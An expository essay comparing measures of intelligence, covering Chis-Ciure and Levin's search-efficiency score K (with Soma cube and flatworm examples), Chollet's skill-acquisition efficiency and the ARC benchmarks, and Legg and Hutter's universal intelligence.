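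The comparison can also start from something other than random selection. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, allows it to start from what would have happened if the solver had done nothing or taken some default action. The lock would usually have stayed shut. An amoeba that did nothing might drift towards food in a current, and that drift would not count towards its score on this kind of measure.

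### How each shortcut cuts the search

K is a single number, so it doesn't show how a solver avoided the search. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow, 2025) examines this using the Soma cube, a puzzle whose seven pieces, each made of three or four small cubes, fit together into a 3×3×3 cube. The puzzle has 240 solutions, not counting rotations and reflections.

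From a typical position, a player has about 29 ways to add a piece, and the number falls as the cube fills up. Kardeş and colleagues wrote a series of computer programs to solve the puzzle, each with a different combination of shortcuts, and counted the positions that each one generated. They then converted this count, N, into an effective branching factor, b, which is the number of options per step in a perfectly regular search of the same size:

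N = 1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴ + b⁵ + b⁶

Small changes in b greatly change the size of a search. A search with a b of 10 has 1,111,111 positions, and one with a b of 5 has 19,531. Halving the options at each step therefore makes the search about 57 times smaller, which would add nearly 1.8 to K.

The simplest program puts a random piece in any free place. When no remaining piece fits, it takes back the last one and tries something else. This is better than blind search because the program doesn't repeat a path that has failed. A truly blind search would add and remove pieces at random, so a K calculated with this program as the baseline would understate how much search the other programs avoid.

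The first shortcut is to fill the cube in a fixed order from one corner, or layer by layer, as a person would on a table. The random program tends to get stuck early because it scatters pieces and leaves awkward gaps. The orderly program makes fewer early mistakes and mostly has to backtrack at the last piece.

The second shortcut is to abandon a position as soon as it is hopeless. Every piece contains at least three small cubes, so no piece can fill an isolated gap of one or two. A program that checks for such gaps can skip every position that would have followed. Computer scientists call this pruning, and it was one of the two most effective changes in the study.

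Another program first tries the empty spot that the fewest pieces can fill. People use the same trick in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT when they start with the column that allows the fewest possibilities. If only one piece fits the spot, there is no choice to make, and if none fits, the program goes back immediately.

The largest saving came from landmarks, which are partly built cubes that lead to many solutions. Before starting the puzzle, the program searches for landmarks and stores them with a list of dead ends. It can then jump to a landmark and search only for the remaining pieces. Kardeş and colleagues compare this to the way experienced chess players recognize familiar groups of pieces. The comparison is plausible, but they tested only programs, so the study can't show how much of a human player's skill comes from each shortcut.

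Finding the landmarks also takes time. A program that stores more of them in advance spends longer preparing and less time solving the puzzle, so whether landmarks raise K depends on whether the cost function includes the preparation. For example, a program might spend a million steps building its list and then solve the puzzle in 10 steps instead of 10,000. If only the 10 steps count, the list adds 3 to K. If the preparation counts too, the list saves no steps overall until the program has solved the puzzle about a hundred times. The same difficulty arises when a person has memorized a puzzle's solution. The AI researcher François Chollet avoids it by defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

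Kardeş and colleagues also translated the Soma cube into a logical formula with more than 150,000 clauses, whose solutions correspond exactly to the ways of building the cube. A computer can solve the formula. No person could reason through it, but many people can solve the wooden puzzle. Two wooden pieces can't occupy the same space, so a player never has to consider thousands of combinations that the formula has to rule out one by one. A player can also see a gap that a program would have to calculate.

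## Whether the score depends on how the problem is described

Blind search would take a different amount of work with the wooden Soma cube than with the formula that describes it, so a solver's K depends on which description a researcher chooses. The researcher can at least count the possible positions of a puzzle, but for a living thing they first have to decide what the possible positions are. Chis-Ciure and Levin's flatworm example shows how much K depends on that decision.

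### Where the flatworm's 21 comes from

Barium blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin use data from a 2019 experiment in Levin's laboratory that exposed worms to barium. About 83 percent of the worms lost their heads within three days. A bud of new tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 a complete head had grown that tolerated barium. In the new heads, about 2,700 of 138,026 transcripts (the working copies that cells make of genes) had become much more common or much less common.

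Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to change exactly ten of these 2,700 genes, and that only one set of ten would work. The rest is arithmetic:

- There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
- If 100,000 stem cells each try one set at a time, they need 5.6 × 10²² rounds.
- At 30 hours a round, this takes about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years.
- The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.

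Dividing the third figure by the fourth gives about 1.9 × 10²¹, so K is 21.3.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, and some of their choices do favour blind search. They leave out the other 135,000 transcripts, and they let a single cell's success count as the whole worm's. They also ignore whether each gene has to become more or less active, which would multiply the possibilities by 2¹⁰ and add 3 to K. But nobody has measured how many genes the worm has to change, or how many different sets would work. Changing these assumptions has drastic effects:

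| Change to the calculation | K |
|---|---|
| None | 21.3 |
| Cells try a new set every 6 hours instead of every 30 | 20.6 |
| The worm takes ten years instead of 37 days | 19.3 |
| The worm has to change eleven genes | 23.7 |
| The worm has to change five genes | 8.6 |
| A million sets of ten would work | 15.3 |
| The worm chooses from all 138,026 transcripts | 38.4 |
| The worm chooses from 132 genes | 8.0 |
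| Only three of the ten genes matter | 1.0 |

The worm's performance hardly affects the result. If it took ten years to grow its new head, K would fall by only 2, while adding an eleventh gene to the assumptions would raise K by 2.4, which is more than the amoeba's entire K. The worm also spent some of the 37 days building the head rather than finding the right genes. Flatworms of a related species can regrow a head in less than a week (Sandmann, Vogg and colleagues, 2011, *The head-regeneration transcriptome of the planarian Schmidtea mediterranea*), but subtracting a week for building would raise K by only 0.1.

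The last row of the table covers the case where three particular genes have to change and changing the other seven does no harm. About one random set in 27 million would then include the right three. The stem cells would find such a set in 273 rounds, or 341 days, so the worm would be only nine times as fast as blind search.

The figure of 132 genes comes from *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026), which compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six untreated worms. It found so few differences even though it counted smaller changes than the 2019 study did. The two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable, because the newer study analysed whole worms instead of heads and counted genes instead of transcripts. But Kapsetaki and colleagues also point out that the 2019 study didn't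 control for regeneration itself. In their experiment, worms that had regrown from a piece of tail without barium differed from intact worms in 1,853 genes. Many of the original 2,700 differences may therefore have more to do with growing a head than with tolerating barium.

A K of 21 also wouldn't mean that the worm used a sophisticated method. Suppose each correct change slightly relieves a cell's stress, and the other cells then adopt that change. If 100,000 cells tried single changes at random, at least one would almost certainly find a helpful change in every round. Ten rounds would take twelve and a half days, well within the 37 days the worm needed. Nearly all of the saving would come from feedback on partial success, as with the clicks on the lock.

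### Which comparisons survive

Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is "only as good as the null model", the blind search used as the baseline. They give the example of a brain circuit with ten thousand neurons and a million connections. A random search could try different connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of impulses, and each choice would give a different K. They consider it a strength of K that researchers have to state such choices openly, so that critics can see how much each one matters.

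This is a good reply to the charge that K's assumptions are hidden, and the table above is only possible because Chis-Ciure and Levin published theirs. But publishing a guess doesn't make it more accurate. Experiments could, for example by blocking the genes one at a time to see which ones the worm needs. Their paper already cites one such result, in which blocking a type of channel called TRPM removed the worms' tolerance of barium.

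Until someone does this for the other genes, the safest comparisons are between solvers with the same problem space and baseline, like two people working on the same lock. If two strains of flatworm took different times, the gap between their scores would be the same in every row of the table. The same is true of the Soma programs that Kardeş and colleagues compared, which all searched for ways to build the same cube.

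Comparing the flatworm with the amoeba is much less reliable, since each has its own baseline. The worm's K of 21.3 is far higher than the amoeba's 2.2 to 2.3, but if only three genes matter, the worm's K falls to 1.0. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to put amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on one scale, and this use of K is the most vulnerable to changes in the baseline.

Comparisons across different problems are more reliable when the possible states are known. *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains* (2014) simulates agents solving a letter-and-digit sum like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Ten letters and ten digits make 3,628,800 possible assignments. Agents that searched without help, making small changes to their current guess, needed about 1.14 times that many tries on average, partly because they sometimes undid their own changes. An agent that drew a completely new assignment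 each time would need 3,628,800 on average. Choosing one kind of blind search over the other would therefore change K by only 0.06.

Researchers could also use a baseline that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the problem. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) measures difficulty by universal search, also called Levin search after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. This method runs all possible computer programs in turn, giving shorter ones more time, until one solves the problem. If a program of L bits can solve the problem in T steps, universal search needs at most about 2^L × T steps.

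Using universal search as the baseline would largely fix the problem with K for the sequence of ten million alternating ones and zeros. Suppose a 50-bit program can write the sequence in ten million steps. Universal search then takes at most 2⁵⁰ times as long as the program, and K falls from about three million to 15. K would still be somewhat arbitrary, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The method also requires a problem whose solutions a computer can check, and nobody can yet write a program that determines which gene changes would save a flatworm.

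### Knowing the answer already

Someone who has memorized the code of the four-dial lock gets a K of 4, the highest possible, while the person who feels for the clicks gets only 2.7. K therefore doesn't distinguish between knowing an answer and being able to work it out.

The best reply is to change the code before every trial. The memorized code will then be right only once in 10,000 trials, so the person who relies on it will have a K of about 0, while the skilled solver will still have 2.7. This fits Chis-Ciure and Levin's account of intelligence, which requires a solver to reach its goal "despite unforeseen obstacles". Their formula doesn't include this requirement, so a researcher has to build it into the test. Even then, the skilled solver may have learned about the clicks from a friend, and correcting for prior knowledge requires a different kind of measure.

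Barium is supposed to be an unforeseen obstacle of this kind. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2025), Levin argues that flatworms are unlikely to have a built-in response to it, because their ancestors would rarely have encountered it. That is plausible, but the worms might have inherited a more general routine for restoring the balance of potassium and other charged particles, whatever disturbed it.

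Kapsetaki and colleagues' results don't settle this. Ten of their 12 worms showed one pattern of gene activity and the other two may have had a second, which doesn't fit the idea that each worm finds its own solution among many. Worms that lived alone also reached almost the same result as worms in groups of 30. Perhaps only one or two solutions exist and every worm finds one of them. But an inherited routine would also produce the same result in every worm, and the worm's K score would then reflect a search carried out by evolution rather than by the worm.

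*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that penalizes memorization directly. The score is the number of independent answers a system can give, expressed in bits, divided by the number of bits needed to describe the system. A single-digit multiplication table holds 100 answers (6.6 bits) and takes about 700 bits to store, so it scores about 0.01. A table for numbers up to two digits holds 10,000 answers (13.3 bits) but takes about 70,000 bits, so it scores 0.0002.

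The ordinary method of long multiplication needs the small table and about 100 bits of rules, or 800 bits in all. It scores 0.017 for two-digit numbers and about 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers, because the same rules produce more answers as the numbers get longer. The big table would score better on K, because it gives each answer in one step. But the rival measure leaves out how long a system takes to answer, so it couldn't distinguish an efficient search from a blind one if both had equally short descriptions. A solver could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

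### No searcher wins everywhere

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never repeat a try do equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a given size. They called their results the no-free-lunch theorems.

Suppose three closed boxes each hold either a coin or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone opens the first box and finds a coin. Four arrangements are still possible, and the second and third boxes each hold a coin in two of them. The same would be true if the first box had been empty. The first box therefore gives no information about where to look next, so no rule for choosing the next box can be better than another on average. A rule such as "look next to a box that held a coin" helps only if coins tend to lie together, and it does harm if they tend to lie apart.

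For K, this means a solver's advantage over chance is always relative to some set of problems. (Averaged over every possible problem, K could still be slightly above 0, because Chis-Ciure and Levin's blind searcher keeps no record of what it has tried.) Anyone who claims that one solver is more intelligent than another in general has to specify which problems count and how much weight each gets.

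The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, but in the real world they don't all occur equally often. Most of the problems in the theorem have no pattern, like Newell and Simon's well-made safe. Real problems tend to have structure, and a solver that can use many common kinds of structure deserves to be called more general than one that can use only a few. The theorem is therefore compatible with general intelligence in the ordinary sense, but it does show that K depends on a choice of problems, and IQ tests depend on a similar choice.

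*Intermittent Cauchy walks enable optimal 3D search across target shapes and sizes* (Stromieri, Natale and Korman, 2026) analysed how a searcher can find rare targets in three-dimensional space. The best strategies for one target shape typically failed for others. But the Cauchy walk, which mixes many short moves with occasional very long ones, did well across shapes and sizes. So a searcher can be good at a wide range of problems, provided that the range is limited.

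The Cauchy walk also makes "blind search" ambiguous, because it too is random and uses no information about where the target is. An amoeba might have a lower K when compared with a searcher using this walk than with one drifting like a particle. Chis-Ciure and Levin avoid the ambiguity by specifying the most random walk that the permitted moves allow, but other random walks could find the goal sooner without using any more information about it.

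### Changing the problem instead of searching it

A chessboard with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover it. Someone who tries to lay them out can fail for hours without learning whether it is possible. But each domino has to cover one black square and one white one, and the two removed corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no layout can work.

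The person who notices this has replaced the problem with one about counting colours, rather than searching the possible layouts efficiently. K doesn't capture that insight in either problem space. In the original space, K can't be calculated, because the goal doesn't exist and blind search would go on forever. In the new space, counting two colours takes so little effort that blind search might do nearly as well, so K would be close to 0.

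Chis-Ciure and Levin write that intelligent behaviour often depends on reformulating a problem, and they consider the ability to adjust one's own problem space a hallmark of biological intelligence. They also suggest that removing a constraint can save more effort than adding a move. Yet they require the blind searcher to work in exactly the same problem space as the solver, with the same moves and costs. If the solver changes the space halfway through, the researcher has to decide which version the blind searcher gets.

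One way to handle this is to count redescribing the problem as another move in the search. *Arguments for the Effectiveness of Human Problem Solving* (2015) includes such moves in its list of things a person might try, which ranges from turning part of a Rubik's cube to searching Google for an existing solution to drawing the problem and then rubbing out parts of the picture. Blind search means trying all such candidates in no particular order. When the candidates include redescriptions, a person who thinks of colours early could get a better K.

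It is hard to decide how likely a blind searcher is to try a new move. Suppose a solver notices that the back of the four-dial lock comes off, and opens it in one move. If a researcher adds this move to the list of 10,000 codes, two of the 10,001 options open the lock, so blind search takes about 5,000 tries and K is 3.7. If the blind searcher instead chooses first between trying a code and removing the back, it will open the lock in about two tries, and K is only 0.3, even though the lock and the insight are the same. The number of tries would be even harder to calculate for drawing a picture, because nobody can list all the possible drawings. The 2015 paper avoids this problem by not formalizing what counts as a candidate, on the grounds that too much formalism would turn an account of human problem solving into one of machine problem solving.

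### Does beating chance amount to cognition?

Even if everyone agreed on a baseline, critics could deny that an efficient amoeba or flatworm has a mind. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* explains that cognition, in the traditional sense, involves forming and using internal representations of the world, usually with a nervous system. Researchers who study simpler organisms often speak of "minimal" or "basal" cognition instead, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

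According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the philosopher Fred Adams accuses researchers like them of shifting between the ordinary meanings of words such as "memory" and much looser ones. Adams thinks a system has cognition only if its internal states represent things, represent them in a particular way, and can be wrong. For example, someone can know a star is visible in the morning without knowing it is the same object they see in the evening. An amoeba that crawls up a chemical gradient may have nothing comparable.

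Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another experiment on flatworms. Normally, the middle piece of a cut worm grows one head. Researchers can use a drug to alter the pattern of electrical voltages across a worm's body, and the worm still looks normal, with one head. But when they cut it, the middle piece grows two heads, and it does so again in later rounds of cutting. The voltage pattern therefore specifies the body that the cells will build after an injury, not the body the worm has now. Chis-Ciure and Levin see this as a simple kind of representation.

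This answers Adams more directly than any value of K does, because it shows that something stored inside the worm guides its later growth and that researchers can rewrite it. A critic could still say that a thermostat's setting also guides its behavior and can be changed, and that a two-headed worm has followed its instructions rather than made a mistake about the world.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to applying the same cognitive terms to very different species. As Chis-Ciure and Levin describe her argument, cognitive abilities evolved together with the particular bodies and nervous systems that produce them, so a label based only on what a system does leaves out the history that defines the ability. They reply that their models do include biological details, such as the tension in an amoeba's outer layer and the time between cell divisions. But these details affect K only through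 the resources each of the two searches uses. Two species with completely different histories can therefore have the same K, as its designers intended, and Figdor would object to this.

A high K alone doesn't show that a system is intelligent, because some things that nobody considers intelligent would have one. For example, a marble released at the rim of a bowl reaches the bottom much sooner than one that moves at random. Levin and Resnik (2026) don't discuss the marble, but in *Mind Everywhere* they require at least persistence and plasticity, meaning that a system keeps working towards its goal despite difficulties and can reach it from different starting points. By their standard, a thermostat has a little intelligence and a piece of granite has none. Complicated behaviour isn't enough either, so researchers have to disturb the system and see what it can do.

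A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim, so it has some plasticity in this sense, but it may get stuck behind a low wall placed in its way. A system that found a way round the wall would have a better claim to intelligence. Testing both with the wall in place would reveal this difference, whereas measuring K in an empty bowl would not.

Levin and Resnik also reply to the complaint that cells merely follow the laws of chemistry. They point out that human brains do too, and nobody concludes that people can't think. In their view, researchers can legitimately call a system intelligent if doing so helps them predict and control it and make discoveries they would otherwise have missed. They cite work in which scientists used simple electrical signals to change what tissues grew into, instead of controlling every gene and cell.

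This is a reasonable test of whether a concept is useful in research, but Adams is asking a different question. Treating tissue as if it had goals could lead to new treatments whether or not the tissue represents anything. No critic seems to have published a direct reply to the 2025 paper. Chis-Ciure and Levin have announced a follow-up with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, meant to connect K with a theory that treats living things as systems that try to reduce surprise.

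## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Someone who has practised on hundreds of identical locks may open the next one in very few tries, but K does not account for that practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a measure of intelligence has to. For decades, AI researchers had judged programs by how well they did one job, such as playing chess. Chollet objects that engineers can produce any amount of skill at one job by building knowledge of it into the program or giving the program unlimited practice.

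People have to learn chess, so someone who plays it well could probably have learned many other things too. We can't infer the same about a program built only to play chess. AI researchers have long complained that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because the chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence and doesn't show any of its own.

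He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience.

### The formula

In Chollet's account, a learner practises a task and then produces a "skill program", a fixed method for doing it. For a new card game, the skill program is the way of playing that the learner ends up with.

To measure knowledge, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A million zeros have a low complexity because one line of code can print them, while a million random digits have a high one. For each task, he considers the shortest skill program that does the task well enough, which we can call the solution. The formula has four main ingredients:

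- The scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that reflects how much it matters.
- Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it practises.
- Experience (E) is the useful new information that the system receives during practice, as a share of the solution. Anything it has already absorbed doesn't count again, but anything it missed counts each time it comes round.
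- Generalization difficulty (G) is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one combined the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that does perfectly in practice.

Chollet illustrates the last of these with a program that labels points on a line. During practice, the program receives two labeled points, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The simplest rule that fits them is to label every number above zero "true" and the rest "false". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. If the simplest rule from practice always worked in the test, G would be 0, and the task could not be used to measure intelligence.

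The formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of G ÷ (P + E)]

The expected value averages over all the ways practice might go. Practice that leaves the system short of the required skill counts as zero.

Suppose the solution to a new card game is 1,000 bits long, and two systems both start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. The first learns the other 800 bits the first time it sees them, so its E is 0.8. The second misses much of the information and has to repeat the same hands, receiving 1,800 bits in all, so its E is 1.8. Both end up playing equally well, so watching them play would not show which learned more efficiently. If G is 0.5, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25, before multiplying by value and skill. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent at this game.

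Now suppose engineers build 900 of the 1,000 bits into a third system, which needs only 100 more. P + E is again 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so dividing by it doesn't penalize the built-in knowledge. But G is at most 0.1, because the system started with the other 900 bits. Its score is therefore at most 0.1, even if it plays as well as the others.

### What each measure charges for

Chollet's formula does not include computing, time, energy or the risk a learner faces while gaining experience, though he thinks these could matter in other settings. It therefore measures neither mental speed nor the amount of search. A system that takes a year to understand three examples gets the same score as one that understands them immediately. Chollet considered the efficient use of information the most useful target for AI research at the time, and suggested that researchers could add the other factors when they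 needed them.

K is lower the more moves a solver makes while working on a problem, whereas Chollet's measure is lower the more the solver knew and practised beforehand. The two measures can therefore rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose Dana and Eli know equally little about four-dial locks, and each practises on locks with different codes until they can open a new one in 100 tries on average. Eli reaches that level after two locks and stops. Dana reaches it after 300 locks, then keeps practising until she needs only 22 tries on average. Dana now has a K of 2.7 and Eli has a K of 2.0. But Eli reached the 100-try level with far less experience, so he has the higher skill-acquisition efficiency.

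Both rankings are valid, since Dana is the better person to call when a lock needs opening today, and Eli is probably the better one to train on a new kind of lock. A researcher could make the two measures more similar by including the practice tries in K's cost function, but K would still not account for knowledge that a solver had from the start.

### A test that nobody was supposed to practise for

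Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one task, a diagonal line has to continue across the grid and bounce off a red obstacle.

The format deliberately resembles Raven's matrices, but the test-taker has to draw the whole answer instead of choosing from eight options. There are 10⁹⁰ ways to fill a 9-by-10 grid with ten colours, so lucky guesses hardly matter. The tasks also avoid words, arrows and anything else that people have to be taught. They assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and some basic geometry, which children have by about age four.

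Chollet wanted a test that neither a machine nor its makers could prepare for, so every task has its own rule and the official scores come from unpublished tasks. People find most of the tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the original private set.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by brute force. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a later, interactive test, describes the method as a search through combinations of hand-written operations, which might include rotating a shape or filling a gap. The computer tries combinations until one reproduces all the examples. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible sequences of four, which a computer can try. This is close to blind search, so its K would be low. Chollet's formula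 ignores the amount of searching but lowers the program's score for its operations, because people who understood this kind of puzzle wrote them.

Brute force remained the usual approach for three years. In 2024, test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting to the examples in each new task before it answers, reached a score of 53.5 percent. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then showed that language models could also make progress by working through a long chain of reasoning before answering.

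ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined more rules in each task. People need about five minutes for a typical task, compared with 30 seconds on the first test. The winner of that year's contest solved 24 percent at 20 cents a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31 percent at 81 cents a task. It reached 54 percent when a company called Poetiq added software that made it check and revise its answers, but this cost $31 a task, nearly 40 times as much. By the end of December, Poetiq had reached 75 percent on the published tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for less than $8 each, as reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

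A year later, the test was nearly solved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on the private tasks and the best scored 91.25 percent.

### What the scores measure

An ARC score measures skill. It is evidence of efficient learning only if the test-taker started with little relevant knowledge or practice, and the systems tested differed enormously in how much they had. So although the best contest score nearly quadrupled in a year, machines did not necessarily become four times as intelligent by Chollet's definition.

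*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. It ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors with no internet access, but it was built on a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned). The contest limits didn't cover the computing or data used to train that model.

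CompressARC is at the other extreme, with only 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. It learns from each puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20 percent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a small model that learned only from about a thousand ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that uses hand-built pattern detectors instead of learned knowledge. It solved 13.33 percent of the published ARC-AGI-2 tasks in about 30 seconds of processor time each.

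Chollet says that efficiency can be compared only between systems that reach the same level of skill. CompressARC and Frieder's entry reach very different levels, so by this rule CompressARC can't be called the more intelligent of the two just because it learns from far less data. A fair comparison would use tasks that both can solve and measure what each needed to solve them.

The scores also don't show how much work a system did on each task. Chollet and colleagues cite an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, a token being a word or part of one. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. If each token counts as one step, their K values on this task differ by 3.2, whatever the baseline. Chollet's 2019 formula would not distinguish the two systems by this difference. But ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, now plots scores against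 the cost per task in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which describes efficiency as part of intelligence.

### Did the models practise after all?

The test's designers believe that the leading models had, in effect, practised for both tests. Their evidence comes from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote when they tested it. The model was given the grids as numbers, and the instructions didn't mention ARC or colours. Yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

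*ARC-AGI-3* also explains how a company could train a model for the private tasks without seeing them. It could ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. The company could repeat this for millions of puzzles, until few of the private ones were really new to the model. The designers think something like this happened, though perhaps not on purpose.

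The colours are good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data, which isn't surprising, since the designers had published hundreds of tasks for people to learn from. But the colours don't show that Gemini had trained on millions of imitations, or how much its score benefited. Exposure alone was probably not enough to score well, because the latest language models, which had presumably seen similar data, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they had to answer without reasoning first.

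There is firmer evidence that practice was possible. The team that won the 2025 contest openly made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles. In 2019, Chollet had written that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will, and he had hoped that ARC's hand-made puzzles would meet this condition, but by 2025 they no longer did. In his formula, such practice raises P and lowers G, so a score of 90 percent counts for less than it would have in 2019.

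### Is efficient learning the same as intelligence?

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions of intelligence and finds several faults with this one. The first is that children learn better than adults, so the definition would make people less intelligent as they grow up. Psychologists already accept that fluid intelligence, which Chollet designed ARC to test, declines from early adulthood, though such a decline would be odd if "intelligence" meant everything an adult can do. Whether a child of eight learns more efficiently than a person of 25 also depends on the scope of tasks. Children may be better at picking up a language but no better at working out the rule behind a grid.

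Chen also argues that machines can memorize hundreds of thousands of items quickly, which would make them far more intelligent than people. This confuses fast learning with efficient learning. Chollet's formula measures how much information a learner needs, not how long learning takes, and memorizing items that come up again unchanged has a generalization difficulty of zero. A machine that needs 100,000 examples where a person needs three would get a low score.

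A better objection is that people don't learn at a constant rate. Suppose one student gets 90 percent of the way to mastering a subject in 10 hours and finishes in 30, while another takes 15 hours to reach 90 percent and finishes in 18. The first student is the more efficient learner if the target is 90 percent, and the second is if the target is full mastery. Chollet's definition allows for this because it fixes a level of skill and counts all the experience needed to reach it, so Chen is wrong to think it assumes a constant rate. But the example shows that the choice of level can decide who counts as more intelligent, and Chollet calls that choice subjective.

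Chen further claims that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. Chollet's position on data is the reverse, since his main complaint is that a system can gain skill through unlimited data. The claim is fairer about computing power, because the formula doesn't account for how much a system uses.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can calculate the formula exactly. Someone who finds a 900-bit program for a task knows that the shortest one has at most 900 bits. To prove that nothing shorter works, they would have to know what every shorter program does, including those still running, and no general method can tell which of these will eventually stop. The choice of programming language, which also affects universal search, makes little difference to the length of a very long program, but it could matter for the short rule behind an ARC task.

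Chollet replies that researchers need only an approximation they can compute. He accepts that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is impractical and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. If two such systems face the same tasks and have to reach the same level of skill, the one that needs less experience is more intelligent.

Language models and people don't start with similar knowledge, and Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes shouldn't take it. Most of a model's extra knowledge is arguably harmless, because his formula hardly penalizes information unrelated to the task, such as French history. But it would penalize practice on millions of ARC-like grids, and only the companies that train the models know how much of that practice there was.

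## The case for judging machines by results alone

Someone who needs a theorem proved or a program repaired may not care how many similar problems a machine practised on beforehand. On this view, a machine should be judged by what it can do. The resources it needs are a separate measure, and they tend to fall over time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, reports results from OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models use a computer to do office work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes per task. Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes. If intelligence were measured as score divided by time, Astra would be about twice as intelligent as Sol, although its score is only a tenth higher. It seems clearer to report the two numbers separately and say that Astra can do somewhat more, and does it much faster.

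### Success in every possible environment

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter worked out the theoretical form of this view. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. A few mention speed or limited resources, but most concern reaching goals and adapting to new ones. Legg and Hutter condensed them into "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

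*Universal Intelligence* (2007) turned this phrase into a formula. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. The environment can be a maze, a game of chess or anything else a computer could simulate. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, so the agent's expected total serves as a score between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its algorithmic complexity, the measure of shortest program length that Chollet later used. Every extra bit halves the weight:

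universal intelligence = sum over all environments of [2^(−complexity) × expected total reward]

Suppose there were only three environments, two simple ones of 3 and 5 bits and a chess game of 12 bits. (Real chess would need far more.) A program that plays perfect chess and earns nothing elsewhere scores 1/2^12, or 0.00024. A crude learner that repeats whatever earned a reward before might average 0.5 in each simple environment and nothing at chess. It scores 0.5/2^3 + 0.5/2^5, or 0.078, 320 times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

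The weights also avoid the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark that wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter admit that a different language can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect this to matter little for very capable agents.

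Universal intelligence measures expected success rather than success on one occasion. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note, but the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" then and survive. Such luck has little effect on a measure that covers many environments.

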